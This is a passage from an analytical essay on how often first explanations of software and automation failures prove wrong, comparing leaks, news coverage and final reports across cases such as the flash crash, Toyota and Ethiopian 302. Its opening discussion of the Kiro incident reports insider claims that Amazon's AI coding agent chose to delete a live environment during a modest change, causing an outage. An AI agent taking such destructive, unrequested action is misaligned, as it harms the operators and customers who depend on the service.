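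Despite the dispute, the two accounts agree that a service failed in December and that the failure involved permissions to change it. Amazon also accepted that engineers had been using an AI tool, since it told the Financial Times that the tool's involvement was a "coincidence". Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not say how long it lasted, so its reply does not directly contradict the figure of 13 hours.

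Much of the disagreement is about which part to call the cause. If the insiders are right, Kiro's decision to delete the environment was the trigger, and the badly configured role contributed by allowing the harm. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer asked to make a modest change might never have considered it, in which case the choice of tool mattered. Settling this would require Kiro's logs, the instructions that engineers gave it, and some idea of how often people and agents make such choices in similar circumstances.

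The accounts conflict more plainly over a second incident. The Financial Times's sources said that AI tools had been involved in another disruption, while Amazon called the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. Amazon's wording neither confirms nor rules out a second incident that did not affect AWS.

Neither side is neutral. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service that failed, and employees who dislike pressure to use AI tools may be quick to blame them. No outside investigator has decided between the two accounts. Amazon reviewed the incident internally and then required a second person to review access to live systems, which should help with mistakes by either agents or engineers.

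### Which parts of a leak to trust

| Leak | Recorded facts | Working hypothesis | Interested party's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, May 2011 | Mostly right, but exaggerated the storm | Crew error: right about the pilots' actions, but not the reasons | Aircraft cleared, which suited Airbus: wrong about its design |
| Uber, May 2018 | Right that the sensors had detected the pedestrian | Software tuned against false alarms: partly right | Unclear whether it served anyone |
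| Air India 171, July 2025 | Right about the switches; the speakers' identities are unconfirmed | The captain's role: undecided | The pilots' federation, speaking openly, blames a system failure: undecided |
| Kiro, February 2026 | Right about an interruption; a second event is in dispute | No outside investigator has offered one | Insiders blame the agent, Amazon the permissions: undecided |

Leaks of recorded facts were the most reliable. A source who has seen a log or heard a recording can repeat what is in it without understanding the failure, and investigators can later check the claim against the same record. A hypothesis about the cause also depends on evidence that nobody has examined yet. In May 2011, for example, investigators knew what the Air France pilots had done but had not yet worked out what the cockpit displays had shown them.

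Four famous cases cannot show how often leaks in general are right. Editors give more space to leaks from well-placed sources, and people soon forget leaks that are not borne out. Several stories may also rest on one source, so agreement between newspapers is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a leak based on a real record can be badly wrong, as the leaked report of a Russian attack in Illinois was.

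A true fact can also mislead if it is leaked early. "No major fault found" means little two days after investigators start reading a recorder, but readers may assume the investigators have checked everything. Readers can judge such a leak better if they know what the source had seen and how much of the evidence investigators had examined by then.

### The case for and against leaking

The best argument for leaks is that they can reveal information that an organisation is withholding only for its own benefit. Amazon published its account of the December interruption about two months later, and only in reply to the Financial Times. The Tempe leak revealed a problem with Uber's software more than two weeks before the NTSB published anything, when the best-known official statement was still Moir's. In 2019, leaks about Boeing's 737 MAX airliner linked its second crash to software already suspected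 in the first.

Leaks can also push investigators to publish sooner. AIN's *History of Flight AF447 Puzzles Experts* (2011) attributes the BEA's update of 27 May to the inconsistent leaks and to pressure from the media and France's transport minister. The BEA had planned to wait for its summer interim report. The update gave the public a reliable sequence of events two months early, but it prompted new speculation. One French website asked why the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, had stayed in a nose-up position after the pilot began to push the nose down.

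However, a source who passes on one sentence from a two-hour recording decides what the public hears, and outsiders can't tell what the rest would have added. In the autumn of 2011, an author published the cockpit conversations from Air France 447. The BEA objected that the book included personal exchanges, disrespected the dead crew and offered partial interpretations that harmed the inquiry, according to AVweb's *French Board Objects To Publication Of Cockpit Conversations*. Del Bono lists contradictory information, loss of trust, grief and language barriers among the BEA's difficulties in communicating.

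Leaks may also discourage witnesses, who may be less willing to admit mistakes to investigators if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper or in court. Indian law therefore keeps witness statements and cockpit recordings confidential. The Pioneer reports that the AAIB told the Supreme Court it faces an "absolute statutory prohibition" on releasing the recordings. The harm to testimony is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of what witnesses chose not to say.

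The strength of these arguments depends on whether anyone will publish a better account. In aviation, a leak usually reveals information that investigators would have released anyway, so the public learns it weeks or months earlier while the witnesses bear the risk. After a failure inside a software company, a leak may be the only account that the company did not write. This makes the leak more valuable, but its mistakes may also last longer because no final report will correct them.

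Strict confidentiality can leave claims unresolved even during an official investigation. By November 2026, the claim about the Air India captain had circulated for 16 months, and the AAIB had published no findings that could confirm or refute it. The BEA's 2011 update offers a possible compromise. It quoted only short passages from the cockpit recording, referred to the pilots by their roles, and gave the sequence of events without stating a cause.

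## How far final reports can serve as the standard

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the final report as correct and measured how close the early explanation came to it. But an early explanation may differ from the final report because it answers a different question, or because the final report is mistaken or incomplete. Competent investigators have also reached different conclusions about the same failure.

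### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. In the worst four and a half minutes, the main indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent, and shares in Apple for almost $100,000. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that no economic or company news could explain such a fast fall and recovery.

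The best-known early explanation of the sell-off was a typing error. CNBC reported that a trader at Citigroup had typed "b" for billion instead of "m" for million in an order that may have involved Procter & Gamble, according to InvestmentNews' *Trading error may have been real source of sell-off* (2010). National Review noted that Citigroup said it had no evidence of a bad trade. NBC Chicago repeated the story but also included a better clue. A source had told the New York Times about an "unexplained surge in selling" that seemed to come from Chicago. The E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, trades on the exchange there.

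Twelve days later, staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) also mentions a trader who sold E-minis that afternoon without buying any, and who accounted for about 9 per cent of the volume while selling.

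The staff's final report, published on 30 September, put that trader's sale at the centre of the crash. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth over $4 billion. The program aimed for 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Buyers withdrew, and traders who operated in both markets spread the fall to shares. Prices began to recover after the Chicago exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

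The regulators did not blame the sale alone. Markets were already nervous about European debt. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said that "there was no one culprit". The staff did not name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) wrote that the seller was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company had said in May that it did not intend to disrupt the market.

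Nearly five years later, the CFTC added another cause. CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept moving them so that they stayed a few steps above the lowest asking price, where they were unlikely to be filled. The CFTC alleged that these orders contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, but did not claim that they were the only cause.

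Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. In a related civil settlement, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the crash. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says that his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. His admission is good evidence of what he did and intended but weak evidence of what caused the crash, because he could not know how thousands of other traders and their programs had reacted.

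Aldrich and colleagues tested this part of the case using every order in the market data, timed to the millisecond. They found that large orders so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash, and found the regulators' account of the large sale consistent with the data. But they conceded that some trading programs may have been watching for such orders, and that nobody can now disprove this. Researchers cannot rerun the day or inspect the programs other firms were using.

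Other research also complicates the regulators' account. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the most active high-speed traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so a sudden change in their behaviour is less likely to have set off the fall. In a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offer what they call "suggestive evidence" for a different starting point. Traders normally buy the E-mini when it is cheaper than an equivalent fund on the stock market and sell it when it is more expensive. This trading connects sellers in Chicago to buyers elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen found that it broke down before the crash, which left the large seller dependent on local buyers.

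In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the seller "became a victim of the crash" because it traded most of its contracts after the breakdown, which cost it roughly $99 million to $230 million extra. He adds that the true cause is still not understood.

The typing error was almost certainly not the trigger, since none of these later accounts supports it. They differ mainly about how much each condition mattered. Judged against the 2015 charges, the regulators' 2010 final report would seem to have missed a contributing cause. But later accounts aren't always better, and the research supports the report more than the charges on this point.

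### Toyota's unintended acceleration

In the Toyota case, investigators and expert witnesses disagreed about what triggered the sudden acceleration. Complaints about the problem drew national attention after a Lexus, made by Toyota, crashed near San Diego in August 2009 and killed four people. Toyota's early explanation was mechanical: floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and, it later added, some pedals could stick. It recalled millions of cars. Critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer controls how much air enters the engine based on the pedal's position.

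The US road safety regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers examined the software and hardware and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported that they had not found an electronic cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described. They did find that two particular faults in the pedal's sensors could together open the throttle without setting off an error code. But repair records did not show the pattern of related faults the engineers would have expected if this had been happening on the road.

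Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, announced that there was no "electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". NASA's engineers had made a weaker claim, writing that nobody could realistically prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the absence of proof of an electronic cause "does not vindicate the system".

In October 2013 a jury in Oklahoma heard the case of Jean Bookout, whose 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit in 2007. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Michael Barr, a software specialist hired by the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code for more than a year. He testified that a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop a program task that controlled the throttle and ran several safety checks. The throttle could then stay open,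 and the *watchdog*, a mechanism that should restart a failed computer, might not detect the failure.

Barr also testified that NASA had worked from wrong information. Its engineers believed the main computer's memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, but in the 2005 Camry it could not. This weakens NASA's finding, since the engineers had reason to think a safeguard covered the fault Barr later described.

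Barr's evidence also had a large gap. Testers had produced the failure in a real Camry by deliberately corrupting its memory, but Barr could not show that the same thing had happened by itself in Bookout's car, because such a fault leaves no trace once the computer restarts. He inferred from the circumstances of the crash that a software failure was more likely than not, which is the standard of proof in a civil case. The jury did not have to identify a particular bug. It found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

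NASA and the jury were also answering different questions, since NASA was trying to explain complaints from across the country and the jury had to decide about one crash. A rare software failure could have caused Bookout's crash even if mats, pedals and drivers' mistakes caused nearly all the others. Toyota's early explanation is therefore well supported for some crashes, including the one near San Diego, but the cause of Bookout's crash is still undecided.

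### The dispute over Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. It was the model's second crash in under five months. A sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air had sent false readings, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Ethiopia's final report appeared in December 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the report's conclusions, which list MCAS's repeated commands as the only probable cause. The contributing factors all concern MCAS's design, Boeing's safety analysis, or the training and information Boeing gave airlines and pilots.

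The NTSB and the BEA, which had taken part for the United States and France, objected. Both accepted that MCAS had played a central role but thought the crew's actions had also contributed, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Annex 13 allows participating countries to have their comments attached to a final report if the investigators do not adopt them. Ethiopia left out the American comments, so the NTSB took the "unusual step" of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022).

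The BEA set out what it thought the report had missed. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft might stall. The crew lowered the nose, but they should also have disconnected the autopilot and the automatic throttle. The captain instead tried to switch the autopilot on, and succeeded at the third attempt. The engines stayed at take-off power, and the aircraft went so fast that the pilots struggled to move its controls. The first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience, seemed overwhelmed. The BEA regretted that Ethiopia had removed the parts of the cockpit transcript that showed this.

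Ethiopia's investigators did consider several of these actions. They noted that the pilots had practised recovering from a stall only in exercises that began with the autopilot on. They also thought that a bulletin Boeing issued after the first crash might have confused the captain. It described a sensor failure "during manual flight only", so he may have believed that the autopilot would solve the problem. In tests, they found the manual wheel that adjusts the tail extremely hard to turn even at a much lower speed, and concluded that speed was not why the crew had failed to turn it.

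Aviation Week's headline *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* goes too far, because the investigators discussed the crew's actions in their analysis, although they left them out of the causes. Such mismatches are not unusual. Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, warned students that different experts often write the chapters of an accident report and that their accounts often disagree.

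The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. NTSB (2023) replied that the evidence pointed to an impact, most likely with a bird, and that Ethiopia had added information the NTSB had not had a chance to review. According to the BEA, the sensor's manufacturer had reached the same conclusion after wind-tunnel tests and presented it to the Ethiopians in September 2019. The manufacturer had an interest in blaming a bird, but Ethiopia would need equally specific evidence for an electrical fault.

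Ethiopia and the United States both had interests to protect. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) lists the state-owned airline and the national aviation regulator as technical advisers. The NTSB represented the United States, which had built and certified the aircraft. The view of the BEA, the French agency, deserves more weight because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and had no obvious reason to shield Boeing.

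The Annex 13 definition of a contributing factor also supports the BEA's position. Reducing thrust further and using the electric trim better would probably have made the crash less likely, even though Boeing's design had created the emergency. Ethiopia's list of factors is therefore too narrow. An early explanation that blamed MCAS would be correct by all three agencies' accounts. One that also blamed the crew's handling would be partly wrong according to Ethiopia's conclusions but correct according to the BEA's comments.

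### Knowing how it ended

Every investigator knows that the failure happened, which makes it hard to judge what people should have foreseen. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by giving people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. He told some readers that a particular outcome had occurred and told others nothing about how the event ended. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

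Readers who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average. Readers told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, or as other readers who did not know it would. Their estimates remained too high, so they could not set the knowledge aside even when they tried.

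The students in these studies read only a few paragraphs, while investigators have months and far more evidence. But more evidence may not remove hindsight bias, because investigators gather it knowing which warnings turned out to matter. The bias can make a missed warning seem far more obvious than it was, though it cannot change the times recorded in a log. The Ohio operator who dismissed a phone call before the 2003 blackout looks careless to anyone who knows what followed. Judging the operator fairly would require knowing how often such calls had turned out to be harmless.

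Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA's managers turned down engineers' requests for images of its damaged wing. The official board called these refusals "missed opportunities". Van der Voort and de Bruijn (2009), in *Learning from Disasters*, reply that NASA encourages engineers to look for weaknesses, so someone will have warned of almost any failure. Managers had also refused many requests without harm. Studying those refusals would help show whether the managers had been careless or had used a rule that usually worked.

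### What investigators look for

Investigators also begin with ideas about what a cause looks like. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them relied on what they called complex linear models, in which several chains of causes and failed safeguards combine to produce an accident. The manuals mainly directed investigators to people, technology, organisation and information. They concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions in its manual, and that those causes then become the problems people fix.

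Lundberg and colleagues studied the manuals more than the investigations, so they did not measure how often a different manual would have led to a different finding. In the flash crash, an investigator's model of how failures happen could have affected the finding. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market may have been so unstable that any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. An investigator who expects a chain of causes will look for the order that started the fall, while one who expects instability will ask why so many orders could have started it.

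Van der Voort and de Bruijn contrasted two Dutch inquiries. After a fire killed 11 people in a detention centre at Schiphol airport in 2005, the Dutch Safety Board asked what would have saved lives, and concluded that there would have been fewer victims if the organisations responsible had paid more attention to fire safety. The Hulshof Commission investigated how Amsterdam officials had let a ship leave with toxic waste, which was later dumped in Côte d'Ivoire. Officials had broken rules in both cases, but the commission also asked how the Amsterdam officials worked on ordinary days, and judged their procedures probably good enough for normal conditions.

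The question investigators choose to ask can also change the fix they recommend. Schiphol's fire detection system had a built-in delay that slowed the firefighters' arrival, but removing the delay would have produced many false alarms. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay to their test car for much the same reason. An investigator who considers only the fatal case may recommend a change that causes problems in normal operation.

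### Why final reports are still the best standard available

Final reports are still more reliable than first guesses, despite these problems. Investigators can often work from flight recorders, logs and physical tests that nobody had examined in the first week. Some agencies, including the NTSB, can subpoena evidence. Companies, unions or other governments may review a draft and point out mistakes. Hindsight bias also affects people who give early explanations, since they too know about the disaster, and they have much less evidence to correct for it.

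The dispute over the Ethiopian report arose partly because the BEA and the NTSB had taken part in the investigation and seen the evidence, so they could challenge the conclusions in detail. The disagreement was limited, since both agencies and the Ethiopian investigators accepted that false sensor data had made MCAS push the nose down.

Investigators do not always get the testimony and data they need. The officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert refused to speak to the FCC, and no recorder captured what the throttle computer in Bookout's car was doing. Review by interested parties can also lead investigators to soften a finding instead of correcting it. Each finding in a final report should therefore be judged by the evidence behind it, rather than trusted because the report is official or came last.

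### A rule for grading final reports

One report can contain both solid and doubtful findings, so the grade should apply to each finding separately:

- **Strong:** The finding rests on a record or test that others can check, and people who have seen the evidence accept it, preferably including someone with a reason to deny it. An early explanation that contradicts it counts as wrong.
- **Fair:** The evidence supports the finding, but its importance is a matter of judgement, or the organisation that failed is the only one to have examined the evidence. An early explanation that contradicts it counts as probably wrong.
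- **Weak:** Informed people dispute the finding with good evidence of their own, or the investigators showed only that something was possible or that they had not found it. An early explanation that contradicts it counts as undecided.

| Finding | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla in Spring: someone was driving | Strong | The car's data and the bent steering wheel agree |
| Ethiopian 302: MCAS pushed the nose down | Strong | All three agencies agree, including the American one |
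| Cloudflare: an oversized file caused the outage | Fair | Replacing the file restored traffic, but only the company examined the evidence |
| Flash crash: the large sale helped cause the fall | Fair | Trading data support it, but researchers disagree about its importance |
| Flash crash: Sarao's orders helped cause the fall | Weak | Aldrich and colleagues found almost no effect on prices |
| Toyota: electronics caused none of the crashes | Weak | NASA did not find a cause but did not rule one out |
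| Bookout: software caused the crash | Weak | Barr showed a possible failure but had no trace of it from the car |
| Ethiopian 302: the crew's actions were not a cause | Weak | The BEA and the NTSB dispute it in detail |

When an early explanation leaves out a finding that the final report includes, the omission should count against it only if that finding is strong or fair. By this rule, a reporter who described the flash crash in 2010 without mentioning fake orders did not make a mistake, but one who blamed a typing error did.

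## How often first explanations are wrong

Nobody appears to have measured how often the first explanation of a software or automation failure is wrong. Doing so would require comparing early accounts with final reports across a large set of failures. The nearest research measures errors in ordinary newspaper stories, wrong first diagnoses inside cloud companies, and how well a program can extract causes from the news.

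### What newspaper audits count

In 1936 the researcher Mitchell Charnley sent newspaper articles to the people cited in them and asked them to mark the errors. Researchers have used this method ever since. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes the largest such audit, which Scott Maier published in 2005. Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers and received 3,287 replies. Sources reported at least one factual error in 48 per cent of the stories.

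The same method found error rates of 60 per cent in five Swiss newspapers and 52 per cent in five Italian ones, although only 15 per cent of the Italian sources replied. Maier's audit also found a higher rate, 61 per cent. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that this rate includes subjective errors, statements that sources considered misleading even if the facts were right. Stray lists eight US audits from 1936 to 2005, with error rates between 41 and 61 per cent.

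These rates are weak evidence of how often explanations of failures are wrong. The most common factual errors in the US stories were misquotations and inaccurate headlines, and the audits also counted misspellings and wrong ages. A story can get all of those right and still give the wrong cause. The method also relies on a story's sources to spot its mistakes. Vern Miyagi, who told reporters that an employee in Hawaii had clicked the wrong item, would presumably have marked that statement as accurate.

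The research does show how wrong accounts spread and go uncorrected. A German study cited by Porlezza and colleagues found that most of the factual errors in news agency reports were already in the press releases. Another found that newspapers multiplied the agencies' errors instead of correcting them. Corrections are rare in the United States too. According to Slate, sources in Maier's research found factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers corrected 23 of them.

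A better way to check first explanations, proposed by two researchers in 1979, is to compare news stories with an official record chosen in advance. Final reports could serve as that record. No published comparison of this kind seems to give an error rate for accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that many facts journalists uncovered about the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes appeared consistent with what investigators later published, but this is a single example and doesn't count the claims that were wrong.

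### First diagnoses in cloud outages

Cloud companies come closer to measuring the accuracy of first diagnoses, because their systems record each time a diagnosis changes. When one of Microsoft's online services fails, an on-call engineer who cannot quickly find the cause assigns the incident to the team that seems responsible. If that team decides the problem is not its own, it passes the incident to another team.

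*An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) reports these reassignments for 20 Microsoft services. Engineers reassigned between 4 and 92 per cent of incidents at least once, depending on the service, with a median of about 10 per cent. *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (Lin, 2019) reports a range of 5 to 68 per cent for eight services. These rates vary too much for a single figure to represent cloud services in general.

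More severe incidents were mostly harder to assign to the right team. Chen and colleagues found an average reassignment rate of 15 per cent at the lowest of five severity levels and 41 per cent at the second highest, but only 1 per cent at the highest, an exception they do not explain. Choosing the wrong team differs from getting the cause wrong, though, and the right team may still start with a wrong theory.

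The closest published figure on causes comes from *AutoARTS*, by Dogga, Bansal and colleagues. Microsoft engineers tag their post-incident reports with a root cause, and the researchers checked 1,241 reports and judged 29 per cent of the tags incorrect. Engineers chose these tags after investigating, so the figure doesn't measure how often first guesses are wrong. In some cases, the engineers had understood the failure but picked the wrong tag from a long, confusing list.

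Dogga and colleagues also analysed 2,051 serious incidents in Microsoft's cloud. More than 75 per cent had several contributing factors, and the average was about 3.6, so an explanation with only one cause will usually be incomplete, even if that cause is right. In one incident, a single customer sent 60 times the load that a service could handle. The original tag listed only the load, which was correct but left out the missing limits on traffic, the resources that failed requests never released, and the lack of early warnings.

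Engineers can also find the right cause and reject it. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) studied 30 software incidents. In two of them, engineers noticed the change that had caused the failure, but nobody understood the connection until hours later. Half of the incidents came from public reports. Sillito and Kutomi looked through 584 reports to find 15 suitable ones, because most gave too little detail about how engineers had detected and investigated the failure.

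Often there is no final account to compare with the first. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) covers outages that large cloud companies reported in 2020. Its analysis of causes excludes 122 outages, about 46 per cent, because the companies gave no root cause. It entirely excludes Amazon's cloud business, which gave a cause for only 2.1 per cent of its events.

### What a program found in the news

In *FAIL*, Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues (2024) used a language model to collect and analyse news about software failures. They searched 11 news outlets for the years 2010 to 2022 and identified 2,457 separate failures in 4,184 of the 137,427 articles returned. To test the program, two analysts read the coverage of about 30 failures and listed the facts by hand. The program extracted 90 per cent of those facts.

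That 90 per cent measures agreement between readers of the same articles. If an article gave the wrong cause, the program and the analysts would both record it, and the test would count this as a success. Agreement was much lower for causes outside the software. The program found 68 per cent of these, and the analysts had agreed with each other on only 40 per cent before discussing them. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues suspect that news articles focus more on visible effects than on hidden causes.

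The database can't show how explanations develop over time without changes. About 81 per cent of the failures had only one article, and for the rest, the program merged early and late coverage into a single record.

### Scoring the cases

Without a published rate, the cases themselves can give a rough count. Seventeen of them have a concluding finding and an early explanation from roughly the first week. Seven do not qualify:

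- Oldsmar, Air India 171, Kiro, the Tesla crash in Katy and the NATS failure of 2026 have no settled findings.
- Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack but never publicly gave it as the cause.
- The leaks about Air France 447 came almost two years after the crash.

The table counts the trigger as right if the account named the event that set off the failure, even if it misdescribed someone's reasons. It counts the responsible party as wrong if the account blamed someone the findings clear, or cleared someone the findings blame. It counts the extent as wrong if the account denied, left out or invented a substantial part of what happened. "Open" means the evidence does not settle the matter.

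| First explanation | Trigger | Responsible party | Contributing causes | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25: no overdose | Wrong | Wrong | Not named | Wrong |
| Horizon: theft or carelessness | Wrong | Wrong | Not named | Wrong |
| Mars Climate Orbiter: mixed-up units | Right | Right | Named | Right |
| 2003 blackout: lightning or fire | Wrong | Wrong | Not named | Right |
| Toyota: floor mats and pedals | Open | Open | Open | Open |
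| Flash crash: a typing error | Wrong | Wrong | Not named | Right |
| Illinois pump: Russian intruders | Wrong | Wrong | None established | Wrong |
| USS John S. McCain: steering failure | Wrong | None named | Not named | Right |
| Hawaii alert: the wrong button | Right | Right | Not named | Right |
| Uber in Tempe: hard for anyone to avoid | Wrong | Wrong | One of five | Right |
| Ethiopian 302: MCAS | Right | Right | Open | Right |
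| Tesla in Spring: nobody at the wheel | Wrong | Wrong | Not named | Right |
| NATS 2023: a faulty French flight plan | Right | Wrong | Not named | Right |
| Cruise: the car braked to limit the harm | Right | Wrong | Not named | Wrong |
| AT&T: its own mistake | Right | Right | Not named | Right |
| CrowdStrike: a faulty update | Right | Right | Named | Right |
| Iberian blackout: too much renewable energy | Open | Open | Open | Right |

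Excluding open cases, 8 of 15 early explanations gave the wrong trigger. Of the 14 that named a responsible party, 9 named the wrong one. Ten of 13 included no contributing cause, and 4 of 16 were wrong about the extent of the failure.

The organisations that blamed themselves gave the most accurate early explanations. Hawaii's emergency agency, NASA, AT&T and CrowdStrike each correctly identified both the trigger and the responsible party. Four cases are too few to prove much, but an organisation has less reason to invent a mistake of its own than to blame someone else.

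A *Wilson interval* shows how uncertain a percentage from a small sample is. With *p* for the share of wrong accounts, *n* for the number of accounts and *z* = 1.96 for the usual 95 per cent level, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

First explanations were wrong about the trigger in 8 of 15 cases, or 53 per cent. With *p* = 8/15 and *n* = 15, the formula gives 0.527 ± 0.225, a range of about 30 to 75 per cent. They were wrong about the responsible party in 9 of 14 cases, which gives a range of about 39 to 84 per cent.

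### Why the true rate may lie outside the interval

The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample, but most of them are well known, and a failure is more memorable when its first explanation later proves wrong. Suppose only 22 per cent of all first explanations name the wrong trigger, but those failures are four times as likely as the others to become well known. First explanations would then name the wrong trigger in about 53 per cent of the well-known cases, as in the table. Nobody knows the size of this effect.

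News coverage is a poor sample of failures. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on aviation accident data, cites evidence that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 as these accidents became rarer. The researchers interviewed in PsyPost's *Analysis of aviation incidents shows how news develops a life of its own* concluded that factors other than reality partly determine which incidents become news.

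Selection can also hide errors, because a wrong explanation may never come to light if nobody investigates, as can happen when an attack is mistaken for a fault. The true rate could therefore be higher than the table suggests, although the overrepresentation of famous reversals probably has a larger effect among cases that people already know.

The count also depends on which early account the scorer picks and how strictly they judge it. A Homeland Security official was playing down the Illinois story on the day it broke, and some early reports of the flash crash mentioned a surge of selling from Chicago. Choosing those accounts would cut the number of wrong triggers from 8 of 15 to 6. A harsher scorer could choose the "Microsoft outage" headlines for CrowdStrike, mark Hawaii wrong because the officer probably did not click by accident, and mark NATS wrong because the flight plan was valid.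 That would raise the number to 11, so the rate ranges from 40 to 73 per cent depending on these choices alone.

The early explanations of the Therac-25 and Horizon failures fit the first-week rule poorly, because the companies gave them privately to hospitals and sub-postmasters and repeated them for months or years. Without these two cases, the early explanation named the wrong trigger in 6 of 13 cases, or 46 per cent.

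### How detail lowers accuracy

The more claims an early explanation makes, the more likely it is that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose an explanation states what broke, who was responsible, why it happened, when it began and how many people it affected. If each claim independently has an 85 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent.

The claims in a real account are rarely independent. Someone who wrongly suspects a hacker will probably also get the responsible party and the motive wrong. If errors cluster like this, more accounts are entirely right, up to 85 per cent if the five claims are always right or wrong together. If no account contains more than one error, only 25 per cent of accounts are entirely right.

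By the same arithmetic, if a typical newspaper story contained 20 independent facts, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, about 46 per cent of stories would still contain an error. Journalists could therefore get the great majority of individual facts right and still have an error rate close to Maier's figure of 48 per cent of stories.

Officials can therefore make their first statements less likely to be wrong by claiming less, but vaguer statements also give people less to act on. For example, "Something went wrong with our software" is often true but doesn't identify what to repair.

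### Are first theories almost always wrong?

Accident investigators often warn against early theories. In Code7700's *Accident Investigation*, a former trainee investigator with the US Air Force writes that almost all of them are "flat-out wrong". The author bases this on personal experience of training exercises, in which the trainees' first conclusions nearly always had flaws. *Not what you might think*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), makes the milder claim that first impressions "often prove wrong", and supports it with five crashes chosen because the early impressions had misled people.

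One can just as easily choose examples of early explanations that were right. Negroni notes in *Speculation about the cause of an air crash* that evidence of an explosion inside a fuel tank emerged within days of the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, although the NTSB took four years to reach a probable cause. FlightGlobal argues that people can often identify the eventual cause as possible or probable quite early.

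The table does not support the strong version of the saying. If 90 per cent of first explanations named the wrong trigger, a random sample of 15 would contain eight or fewer wrong ones only about three times in 10,000. The cases are not a random sample, but if they include too many famous reversals, the true rate is even lower than the table's.

The saying is more accurate if "wrong" includes "incomplete". Of the 14 accounts that can be scored this way, 12 gave the wrong trigger or party, misstated the extent of the failure, or named no contributing cause. The two exceptions were the first accounts of the Mars Climate Orbiter and CrowdStrike failures.

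The claim that first explanations are usually wrong may also be true of theories rather than accounts. After a disaster people propose many theories, and most contradict one another. Canadian officials alone offered three about the 2003 blackout. If five theories name five different triggers and there was only one, at least four are wrong, even if the most widely reported theory is right. An investigator who hears every theory will therefore remember mostly wrong ones, but the leading explanation that readers see may be right more often.

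### A better study

A sound study would include every investigation that certain agencies closed within a fixed period. The NTSB's public dashboard, which lets users filter US civil aviation accidents by year and findings, could supply part of the list. Researchers should select cases by what was known at the start, such as whether an automated system was in use. Searching the findings for software would leave out failures like the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, where early coverage suggested a software fault but investigators blamed the driver.

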